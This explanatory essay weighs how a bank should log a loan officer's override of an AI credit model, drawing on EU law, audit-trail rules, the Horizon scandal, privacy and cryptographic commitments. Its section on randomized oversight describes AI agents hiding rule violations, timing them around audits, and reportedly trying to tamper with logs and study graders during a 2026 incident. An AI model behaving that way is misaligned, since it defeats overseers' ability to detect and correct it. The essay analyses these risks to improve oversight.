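The EU's AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so its logging rules are written for systems like the bank's. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's text of the Act with this year's changes, gives the current wording. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

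Article 19 of the Act requires providers, which develop the system, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, which use the system, such as the bank. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

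If the borrower stops paying after 14 months, a bank that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could already have deleted entry 5. A regulator could argue that six months does not suit the purpose of a credit system, but the logging articles do not set a longer minimum for credit.

Entry 5 also holds more than these articles require. They concern events that the system records automatically, and their general requirements do not mention the reviewer's name or reason. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in camera footage. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, and the log must identify them. The log must also record when each use began and ended, the reference database searched and the input that produced the match. The two-person rule does not apply to police,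 migration, border and asylum systems where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not require logs to be tamper-evident or mention hashes, signatures or outside copies, so a database that administrators can edit unnoticed could satisfy their wording. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. That gives the bank a reason to keep intruders out, but its own log administrator is neither unauthorised nor a third party.

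Instead, the Act gives authorities access to the records. Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs it controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers must also cooperate with authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, adds stronger powers for the AI systems that the European Commission's AI Office supervises directly. The Office's officials can enter business premises, copy and seal records, and order a company to retain data. A company that refuses an inspection can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A bank would normally answer to a national authority instead. These powers can stop someone from deleting a log after an investigation begins, but they cannot reveal that it was altered months earlier.

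The rules also don't apply yet. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The stated reason is that technical standards and national arrangements for supervision were late. Systems in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after it. If the bank keeps using credit model 3.2 without such a change, its log could stay outside the Act for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes.

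### The unfinished standards

Two draft standards describe AI logging in more detail. Their final wording may matter as much to the bank's engineers as the Act does, because a company that follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

The international draft is ISO/IEC 24970. Voting on the version in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) closed on 10 February 2026. Smith reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), that the text had reached the final-draft stage. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects its requirements to the AI Act. National standards bodies began reviewing the European draft on 28 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists publication for 30 May 2027. If that date holds, providers of credit systems will have about six months to adapt before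 the Act's rules apply. Smith stressed that neither standard was final.

The international draft would cover some human decisions as well as technical events. Its triggers for logging include human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes this oversight as interventions by users or operators. The officer's override would fit that description. According to VDE, the organisation would also have to decide who can read, write or delete logs. It could share logs with a third party only if the recipient had permission, could keep them secure and would delete them when no longer needed.

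These are access controls that the operator manages. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft, includes a clause on log protection and privacy. A requirement for tamper evidence would fit in that clause and would give the bank a practical reason to make its logs tamper-evident, which the Act's logging articles do not.

### Older rules for brokers and drug companies

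Two American regimes have dealt with similar problems for much longer. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or their customers. Until 2023, firms that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage. They can now use a system with a complete audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and must let an examiner re-create the original record.

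The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable rule, 21 CFR Part 11, for electronic records that its other regulations require, such as drug manufacturing records. Companies must limit access to authorised people and keep secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the time of each change. A change must not hide what the record contained before. Companies also need written policies that hold employees responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures.

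| | AI Act logging articles | SEC Rule 17a-4 | FDA 21 CFR Part 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long to keep records | At least six months, unless other law differs | Three or six years for most records | As long as the underlying FDA regulation requires |
| Changes to a record | No specific rule | Storage prevents them, or a trail preserves the original | A trail preserves the earlier content |
| Hash held by an outsider | Not required | Not required | Not required |

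If the bank had to follow either American rule for its loans, it could not replace the reason in entry 5 without keeping the old text available, along with the name of whoever changed it. Both rules therefore support the idea that a regulated firm can keep its own evidence, but they require more of the firm than the AI Act's logging articles do.

However, the firm still runs the system that records the changes. An employee who controls the database and its audit trail can alter both.

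*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes the same point about an AI agent that checks purchase orders against invoices. An operator with access to the underlying machine can rewrite the agent's exception log without detection, whereas inclusion and consistency proofs would expose the change. The paper offers a logical analysis and no experiment, but it identifies the main objection to in-house logs, that the organisation keeping them may be the wrongdoer.

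### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-known example of this objection comes from the British Post Office. In 2000, it introduced an accounting system called Horizon in all its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, used it to record sales and payments. Every four or five weeks, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and the subpostmaster compared this with what was there. For example, if Horizon showed £10,000 in cash and the safe held £7,000, the branch had a shortfall of £3,000.

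The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for such shortfalls. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, between 2000 and the autumn of 2013 it prosecuted subpostmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales, using Horizon's data to prove that real losses had occurred. The subpostmasters argued that the software produced false shortfalls, but the Post Office blamed carelessness, fault or crime.

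The subpostmasters did not have access to most of the evidence that could settle the dispute. Fujitsu, the supplier, ran Horizon and held its audit data, and even the Post Office had to request it from Fujitsu. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, notes a dispute over whether Fujitsu's charges had discouraged the Post Office from asking. English courts at the time also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Courts readily accept business records, which makes an in-house log convenient for the bank, but this worked against the subpostmasters because they could not inspect the system.

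In a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, Fraser had to decide whether the Post Office or Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without a subpostmaster's knowledge, whether permission controls limited this power, and whether the system logged its use. He found that Fujitsu had been able to change branch data without the subpostmaster knowing, and that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls. The subpostmasters' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), report in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the court found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled for their clients.

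Fujitsu had access controls. An email exchange between the Post Office's solicitors and Fujitsu (Gribben, 2019, in *Remote access*) lists separate roles for auditors, network managers and database access, as well as emergency access with full control of a machine. These roles limited what Fujitsu's employees could do, but they gave a subpostmaster no way to find out whether an employee had changed his accounts.

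The inquiry's chairman, Wyn Williams, concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised that Horizon had faults, yet they "maintained the fiction" that its figures could be trusted (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Legal consequences have come slowly. Financial redress had reached about £1.628 billion by 26 June 2026 (BTW Media, *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal*), but the police were waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending any charges (Post Office Scandal, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*). A threat of punishment more than two decades away is unlikely to worry a manager deciding today whether to disclose a fault.

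Tamper-evident logging would not have prevented the whole scandal. If a bug created a false shortfall, a hash chain would have preserved the wrong figure. Outside checkpoints could have shown whether anyone changed a branch's data after a given date, which would have helped with remote access. Horizon is stronger evidence against relying on separation of duties. The Post Office and Fujitsu were separate companies, but both had an interest in Horizon's reputation, so neither was an independent check on the other.

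### When more audits lead to better concealment

One response to Horizon would be to inspect operators more often and punish them more severely. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines when that works for AI agents, and notes that the same mechanisms apply to people. In its model, an agent can do a task in an authorised way or break the rules. If it breaks the rules, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding this, for example by rewriting its command history. The agent's provider chooses how often to audit and how large the penalty is.

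In simplified form, breaking the rules pays if

g − k − p × d × S > 0

To deter the agent from breaking the rules, the provider needs the probability of an audit, p, to be at least (g − k) / (d × S), where g is the gain from breaking the rules, k is the cost of concealment, d is the probability that an audit finds the violation despite the concealment, and S is the penalty. This condition must hold for every method of concealment that the agent could choose.

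Suppose the penalty is 100 and an audit always finds an open violation. Concealment costs 4 and cuts the chance that an audit finds the violation to 20%. With these invented numbers, two agents that gain different amounts from breaking the rules respond differently to more audits:

| Probability of an audit | Agent that gains 5 | Agent that gains 10 | Chance of catching the agent that gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
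| 4% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 4% |
| 10% | Complies | Violates and conceals it | 2% |
| 35% | Complies | Complies | – |

When the audit rate rises from 4% to 10%, the agent that gains 5 from breaking the rules stops doing so, but the agent that gains 10 starts hiding its violations, and the provider catches it half as often despite the extra audits. An auditor who looked only at the number of violations found might conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

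A larger penalty can make frequent audits unnecessary. If the penalty were 1,000, auditing slightly more than 3% of the time would deter both agents. A provider can set a penalty that high for an AI agent because the provider writes the agent's training objective. It has less freedom with people, who have limited wealth and can refuse the job.

But legal penalties deter tampering with a log only if some evidence of the tampering survives, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on them to protect the log. Suppose the agent that gains 10 could erase every trace by giving up 4 of that gain. It would come out 6 ahead however often the provider audited and however large the penalty was. The provider would have to protect the evidence better, make concealment harder or reduce the gain from breaking the rules.

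Rare audits are also weak when an agent can find out beforehand whether one is coming, because it can then break the rules only when none is. Gans and Holden show that heavier penalties cannot solve this, because the agent can time its violations to avoid them. A bank that inspects its loan log on the first Monday of every quarter gives its staff the same opportunity.

The model is theoretical, and whether the catch rate falls in practice depends on how easily an agent can hide its actions. But agents do try to hide their actions. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack found that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs.

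Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence of the main violation withstood these attempts. They blame the incentives instead. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and an agent that stopped earned nothing. The worst penalty the agents expected was to lose credit for the task, so cheating could not leave them worse off than stopping. The grading method was also fixed in advance, which gave them a reason to study it.

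### How defenders of in-house logs reply

That incident gives this view some support, because the most important records survived even though the agents aimed to change the evidence. An AI agent has only the permissions that its operator gives it or that it steals, so good access controls can keep it away from its own log. The same is true of the loan officer. The bank is a reasonable choice to protect entry 5 from most of the people and programs that might tamper with it.

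They can also argue that Horizon shows a need for better disclosure more than for cryptography. The subpostmasters needed to see error reports and records of remote access, which hashes of their branch accounts would not have given them. A court can order disclosure, and a regulator can demand access before a dispute reaches court. The SEC's rule goes further by requiring a broker-dealer to name a senior officer or an outside company that promises to give regulators the firm's records if the firm fails to do so.

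The bank could also make its separation of duties more independent by having its internal auditors report to the board instead of the head of lending, and by having an outside company administer the log. These changes would help against a dishonest department, but they would help less if the board itself wanted to hide a pattern of careless lending or if the outside company feared losing the contract.

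The two camps therefore disagree less than they sometimes suggest. Anyone who keeps a judgment log needs access controls, because a hash won't stop a curious employee from reading about the father's stroke. Those controls are weakest when the bank's own leaders are under suspicion, and legal penalties help little if those leaders can destroy the evidence. An external checkpoint reduces much of that weakness at little cost.

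## The view that less should be recorded and kept

Data protection authorities and privacy advocates would rather the bank had never recorded the stroke of the applicant's father. An external checkpoint can show that the bank has not rewritten entry 5, but it does not protect the father's privacy. Access controls keep most employees from reading about the stroke, but they do not stop a thief with an administrator's password or a court that orders disclosure.

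Supporters of this view argue that any protection for stored data can fail. Thieves steal encryption keys, employees abuse their access, and a company that promised privacy can go bankrupt. But nobody can steal information that was never recorded, demand it in court, sell it or find a new use for it.

Deleting entries sooner also limits what a thief can steal. A bank that writes 1,000 entries a day and keeps them for ten years holds about 3.65 million. If it deleted them after two years, a thief who broke in would find about 730,000.

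The people in the log also have little control over the risk. The father gains nothing from having his illness recorded. If the log leaks, the bank can replace passwords and account numbers, but it cannot make his medical history secret again.

### A database without a password

Logs can leak without a skilled attacker. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys and users' conversations with the chatbot. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

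Defenders of in-house logs can fairly point out that ordinary access controls would have prevented this leak. But those controls have to work every day, on every copy, and at every supplier. The break-in through Cursor's supplier would have mattered much less if software had removed the passwords from the records the attacker reached.

### The ChatGPT logs in court

A company that protects its logs from theft may still have to hand them to an opponent in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles in AI systems, and other news organisations joined it. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how the chatbot used their work.

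In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts stopped OpenAI from storing their exchanges, because OpenAI had no copies to preserve.

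The news organisations also asked for copies. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations, but wanted to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that on 7 November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and that she refused to reconsider in December. In the November order, she found that OpenAI had not explained how this endangered users' privacy when a protective order already restricted the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

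On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders, writing that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents" (quoted in MLex, 2026, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*). He also rejected OpenAI's plan to search the logs first (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which can decide claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

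The users were not parties to the case, and most had presumably never thought of their chats as evidence. The sample was also a tiny part of what a court could have demanded, since OpenAI routinely keeps tens of billions of conversations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). But the rulings give some support to removing identifying details from logs, a milder remedy than recording nothing. OpenAI had done this with the sample, and it was one reason the judges saw little threat to privacy.

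### The Character.AI auction

Logs are also property, which a bankrupt company has to sell. Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and on 4 November the court approved rules for an auction (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as its opening bidder. The bidder had existed for one day and offered $10 million in cash, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

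The sale included private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included location data and the internal risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. These scores are the part of the sale most like a judgment log, because they record what the company concluded about particular people. Hong reports that the proposed contract did not limit how the buyer could use or share the data.

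The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). They asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data from the sale. Consumer groups had also tested a character that posed as a therapist and told them that anything they shared would stay private (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The judge let the bid open the auction on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, later identified as the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

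Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement of 2 December, values the bid at more than $32 million. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), in The News International, puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the data will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. The court still has to approve the deal, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

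Excluding the minors' data improves on the opening terms, but adults' chats will still go to a company that did not exist when they wrote them. A bank's records can also pass to another company without the bank failing, because banks routinely sell unpaid loans to debt collectors. If the bank sold this borrower's loan with its complete records, a collector could read about her father's stroke.

### What the loan entry needs

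Three principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reflect this view. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for stated purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation limits the organisation to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for those purposes. Storage limitation forbids it to keep data that identify people for longer than the purposes require.

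Suppose the log's stated purpose is to let auditors, courts and applicants check how the bank reached its lending decisions. The bank can then go through entry 5 field by field and ask what that purpose requires.

| Field | Reduced entry 5 | What the bank leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Afternoon; file open for 11 minutes | The exact minute, which helps to identify the officer |
| Model version | Credit model 3.2 | Nothing |
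| Input | Case number and versions of the documents used | Copies of documents that are already in the loan file |
| Recommendation and score | Refuse; 31% | Nothing, since the applicant may want to contest them |
| Reviewer | R-17 | The staff number |
| Decision | Override | Nothing |
| Reason | "Income fell temporarily. Employer's letter confirms full pay since June." | The father and his illness |
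| Resulting action | Loan approved | The sending of the offer, which the loan file shows |

An auditor can still check whether the override followed the lending policy. She looks up the case number, reads the employer's letter and compares it with the officer's reason. She can also see which model gave the advice and that the officer had the file open long enough to read it. If she needs to question him, she can ask the bank who R-17 is.

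The reduced entry adds one fact, that the officer spent 11 minutes on the case. The original entry showed when he decided, but the time he spent is better evidence of whether he reviewed the case. Under purpose limitation, the bank would need a separate justification to use this figure to rank its officers. Recording the time may also change how they work.

The loan file still contains a lot of personal data, including anything the applicant wrote about her father. The bank needs that file to manage the loan, but it doesn't need a second copy in the log, with different readers and a different deletion date.

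Regulators apply these principles to logs as well as to customer databases. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) describes a Belgian case from 2022 about a company's logs of people's requests to have their data erased. The company needed some record to prove that it had dealt with the requests, but the regulator reprimanded it for logging more information than that required. Sun and colleagues draw three rules for logs from the GDPR. Logs should not contain data that the company has erased elsewhere, should record only what is essential, and should expire on a set date.

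### Removing details before writing

Because the bank cannot rely on every officer to leave out a relative's illness, it can put a filter between the officer's screen and the log. The filter finds account numbers and email addresses by their pattern and can use a language model to find names, illnesses and family details. If it flags "after his stroke", the software prompts the officer to rephrase before it stores anything.

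The order matters because software copies log entries quickly. Within minutes, the original text may be in a nightly backup, a search index and a supplier's monitoring system, so a bank that cleans the entries later has to find every copy.

Filters miss some sensitive details and remove some text that should stay. If 10,000 reasons each contain one sensitive detail and the filter catches 95% of them, 500 details still reach the log. If the filter wrongly removes the mention of the employer's letter, the auditor permanently loses the evidence for the override. Asking the officer to approve the new wording reduces the risk of losing evidence and keeps the reason in his own words.

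### Hiding the reviewer's name

Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes and stores the key separately. At the bank, the personnel department could hold an identity table that links R-17 to the officer's staff number. The log administrators could not open the table, and the personnel department could not open the log. A thief would have to break into both systems to learn who made the override.

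The code should be random. If it were a hash of a five-digit staff number, a thief could identify the person by hashing all 100,000 possible numbers in less than a second. The exact time of each decision can also go in the identity table, so that it is available in a dispute.

R-17 is personal data for the bank, just as the staff number was, but it may not be for an outside auditor who doesn't have the table. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people.

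But colleagues may not need the table to work out who R-17 is. Suppose the branch has 12 loan officers and everyone can see the staff rota. A colleague who gets hold of the log can look up when R-17 made decisions and rule out everyone who was off at those times.

| R-17 made a decision on | Officers on shift | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Monday afternoon | Adams, Baker, Chen, Diaz, Evans, Fox | All six |
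| Tuesday morning | Baker, Diaz, Fox, Grant, Hall, Ito | Baker, Diaz, Fox |
| Saturday morning | Chen, Diaz, Hall, Jones | Diaz |

Three entries are enough to identify Diaz, even though the log gives only the half-day. This rota makes identification easy, but it would be nearly as fast with random shifts. If each officer worked a random half of all shifts, five of R-17's shifts would rule out all 11 colleagues about 70% of the time, and ten would do so about 99% of the time.

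The officer's writing can also identify him. A manager who reads his emails every day may recognise a favourite phrase in the reason field. Software can compare such habits on a large scale. In 2012, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tried to match anonymous texts to 100,000 bloggers and picked the right author more than 20% of the time. The reasons in a loan log are much shorter than blog posts, but an attacker at the bank has only 12 people to choose from and can collect hundreds of entries under one code.

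Sun and colleagues describe a Danish taxi company that anonymised 9 million records of customers' rides but kept enough other information to reconstruct the data. In 2019, the Danish data protection authority proposed fining the company 1.2 million kroner.

The bank could give each officer a new code every day. The rota would then leave about six candidates for each code, though style could still narrow them down. But an auditor could no longer see that one officer had overridden every refusal for a month. The personnel department could calculate override rates for the auditor from the identity table, if she trusts it to do so honestly. Alternatively, the bank could use commitments to prove the rates without showing the entries.

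Fixed reason codes would remove the officer's style, but they would also bring back the empty formulas that Brandes found in online platforms' statements. A language model could rewrite each reason to hide the style and keep the content, but then the log would no longer contain what the officer wrote. Because both methods make the record worse, it is more sensible to accept that insiders can often identify R-17 and to limit who can read the reason field.

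### Different views for different readers

The bank can also show each reader only part of an entry. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for separate roles, all linked to the same identifier. For entry 5, the applicant would see the AI's recommendation, the officer's reason and a way to complain. An engineer would see the model version and any errors, but not the officer's reason. The auditor would see the override and the version of the lending policy that applied.

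The shared identifier keeps the views consistent. If the bank gave the applicant and the auditor different explanations, the two of them could use the identifier to see that both explanations refer to the same decision. Without it, the applicant might not be able to tell the bank which decision she was disputing.

Shi and DiFranzo treat excessive logging as a risk in itself, but few of the developers and researchers in their review seem to have given it much attention. Only 9 of the 63 documents clearly addressed privacy or surveillance, although another 38 did so in part. Separate views stop an engineer from reading the officer's reason, but the complete record still exists, and a thief, a court or a buyer can get all of it.

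### Deleting on time

To delete old entries reliably, the software can give each field a deletion date when it writes the entry. The bank might keep the officer's reason until the loan ends and the time for legal claims has passed, but keep the number of minutes for only two years. It could keep the model version and the decision longer as statistics, after removing the case number and the reviewer's code.

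France's data protection authority recommended in 2021 that organisations normally keep logs of users' activity for six months to a year. That period suits a record of who opened a file better than it suits a judgment log, for the same reason that the AI Act's six-month minimum may be too short for loans. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting the retention period by type of action, leaving people enough time to discover what happened to them, and preserving the relevant records once a dispute begins.

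Preserving log entries requires a way to suspend their deletion. If the applicant complains, the bank should be able to keep entry 5 without keeping everyone else's entries. Someone also has to turn deletion back on later, or the bank will keep the entry permanently.

Data can remain after their deletion date. Sun and colleagues examined Elasticsearch, a widely used search program. When a user deletes a document, the program marks it as deleted and removes it later, but copies can remain in backups and event logs indefinitely. The researchers wrote a script that removed selected data from all these places and tested it on a 33-gigabyte collection of posts. Clearing temporary copies cut search speed to 50–60% of normal for a few seconds, and replacing the backup took about 24 minutes, so a bank could easily do this overnight.

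Hash-chained logs are harder to clean, because removing an entry can break the evidence that the others are intact.

### What a minimal log can hide

A bank that wants to conceal careless lending also has reasons to record little and delete it early. It can call this data minimisation, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether that is the real reason. The bank's lawyers might even recommend it, since a court cannot order the bank to produce an entry that it has already deleted.

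The OpenAI case shows how such a suspicion arises. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They accuse it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also say the company erased billions of records that a court had required it to preserve, according to a French report, *Le New York Times accuse OpenAI d'avoir menti sur son incapacité technique*. These are one side's allegations, but deletion that protects users can also destroy evidence that someone else needs to prove a claim.

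People recorded in a log may also need it as evidence. Lexgo's *Workload is not an excuse* describes an employee who asked for his records to check whether his employer had recorded and paid all his hours. The employer gave him a single timesheet and said copying the daily forms would be too much work. The data protection authority rejected the employer's argument that the request was unclear. The employee needed the detailed forms because a summary written by the employer could contain the mistake he was looking for. If an organisation has kept only a summary, the right to see one's own data does little to help people find such mistakes.

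The reduced entry 5 has the same weakness. Suppose some officers distrust applicants who care for sick relatives and refuse them more often. Full reasons might reveal the pattern, but a log containing only "income fell temporarily" would hide it.

Defenders of minimisation reply that the bank should start with the questions an audit has to answer and choose the fields needed to answer them. Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that whoever will judge the case should decide what evidence is sufficient. The GDPR also supports their position, because it requires data to be adequate for their purpose as well as limited to it, and an entry too thin to explain a decision is not adequate.

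| Question for the audit | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Did an officer review the case? | Reviewer's code, minutes spent on the file |
| Did the override follow the lending policy? | Reason, case number, version of the policy |
| Did a new model change the results? | Model version, recommendation, score, decision |
| Can the applicant contest the decision? | Recommendation, reason, documents used, identifier |
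| Do officers treat carers unfairly? | A category such as "cares for a relative", for a sample of cases |

This list adds the policy version, which entry 5 lacked, but nothing on it requires the father's diagnosis. Sampling also limits how much the log holds about carers. If the bank recorded the category for one in 50 of 10,000 cases, it would have a sample of 200. If carers made up a tenth of applicants, about 20 would be in the sample, enough to reveal a large difference in treatment but not a small one. A sample rarely helps an individual applicant, because any given case has a 98% chance of being left out. The bank could send her the officer's full reason when it makes the decision, so that she keeps proof even if the bank later deletes its copy.

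The bank should not draw up the list alone, because it could leave out awkward questions. Auditors and consumer groups could propose questions, then try to resolve old disputes using only the reduced entries. There is little research on how well this would work. Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies and found none that was mainly about minimisation. They also found little evidence on how organisations resolve conflicts between erasure requests and legal duties to preserve data.

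Even a well-chosen list of log fields cannot anticipate every dispute. The Times sued about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and an engineer choosing the fields before launch might not have foreseen a newspaper's copyright claim. The bank should therefore be quicker to delete details about bystanders, such as the father's stroke, than the officer's reason for the override or the means of identifying the officer. It can explain the override without the stroke, but if it deletes the reason too early, neither the bank nor the borrower can recover it.

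## The view that a log can be checked without being shown

Some cryptographers think the bank can keep all of entry 5, including the officer's reason, and still protect the applicant's father. It would prove to an auditor that a particular statement about the entry is true without showing her the entry. An auditor checking whether an officer reviewed every refusal does not need the applicants' names or illnesses, but she reads them today because she has no other way to check. If she learns only the fact she is checking, much of the conflict between traceability and privacy disappears.

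Ordinary encryption does not achieve this, because whoever has the key can read everything and whoever lacks it can check nothing.

### Why a plain hash hides little

If the bank gave the auditor hashes in place of the sensitive fields, she could guess a date of birth as easily as a hashed staff number, because a century contains only about 36,500 dates. She could guess a decision field that holds either "approve" or "refuse" in at most two tries.

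Some published designs take too little account of how easily a hashed value can be guessed when there are few possibilities. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (Soto and Soto, 2026) lets institutions such as trade unions exchange hashes of internal events while keeping the events private. Soto and Soto argue that nobody can derive the private data without breaking the underlying cryptography. That is true of the minutes of a long debate, but if the event is one member's yes-or-no vote, an attacker can find it from a plain hash by guessing, without breaking any cryptography. Each message also states the type and time of the event, so the attacker has less to guess.

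Socket, a software security company, lists an audit tool for AI systems that can replace e-mail addresses with their SHA-256 hashes. Anyone with a staff directory could hash every address in it and see which one matches a hash in the log.

Encryption can leak information in a similar way. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (Zieglmeier and Loyola Daiqui, 2021) points out that encrypting the same value with the same public key gives the same result, unless the method adds randomness. Without randomness, a thief could sort the bank's encrypted decisions into two groups, and if he knew the outcome of one application, he would know which group was which.

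### Adding a secret to the hash

The remedy is to hash something unpredictable along with the data. For the decision in entry 5, the bank draws a salt of 256 random bits, joins it to the word "override" and hashes the result. An outsider now has to guess the salt too, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The bank has to keep each salt secret until it wants to reveal the field, because a thief who had the salt would again need only two guesses. Storing salts next to their hashes, as websites often do for passwords, would therefore be useless here. The bank also needs a different salt for every field, because otherwise an auditor who received the salt to check the decision could use it to guess the date of birth.

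Instead of salts, the bank could use one secret key to calculate a message authentication code for every field, so it would have only one secret to store. Equal values would give equal codes, which would let the bank recognise a returning applicant without storing her name. But outsiders would see the matches too, and an auditor who received the key could test guesses at every field in the log. Salts are therefore better for revealing one field at a time.

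Cryptographers call the general tool a commitment:

C = Commit(m, r)

The bank computes a commitment C from the data m and a random value r. It publishes C now and can open it later by revealing m and r, so that anyone can recalculate C. The commitment is hiding if C reveals nothing about m, which protects the applicant's privacy. It is binding if the bank cannot open C as anything other than m, which stops the bank from changing the data afterwards.

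In the salted version, C is the SHA-256 hash of m and r joined together. To open "override" as "accept", the bank would have to find two inputs with the same hash, and if it could do that, hash chains and Merkle trees would fail too. Other commitments, such as Pedersen's, hide the data even from somebody with unlimited computing power, which suits medical details that will still be sensitive in 40 years. But their binding depends on a mathematical problem that a powerful enough computer could solve, because no commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding.

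### Opening two fields of the loan entry

Suppose the bank sent the loan offer at 14:05, and the auditor wants to know whether an officer had decided by then. She needs the time and the decision from entry 5 but not the applicant's name, which is in the input field. Showing her only those two fields is called selective disclosure.

The bank prepares for this when it writes the entry. It makes a separate commitment to each of the eight fields and combines them in a small Merkle tree, whose root stands for entry 5 in the day's log. When the auditor asks, the bank sends her this:

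| Field | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|
| Time | "14:02" and its salt |
| Model version | The commitment |
| Input; recommendation and score | One hash covering both |
| Reviewer | The commitment |
| Decision | "Override" and its salt |
| Reason; resulting action | One hash covering both |

She hashes the two open fields with their salts, combines the results with the four hashes and compares the resulting root with the one in the log. If they match, the bank cannot have changed 14:10 to 14:02 since it sent its checkpoint. The four hashes take up 128 bytes, and she learns nothing about the applicant from them.

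The bank can open different fields of the same entry for the applicant, such as the recommendation and the reason. With commitments, the applicant and the auditor can each check the bank's answer independently, as long as both use the same checkpoint. If they only received separate views, they would have to compare them to find out whether the bank had given them different reasons.

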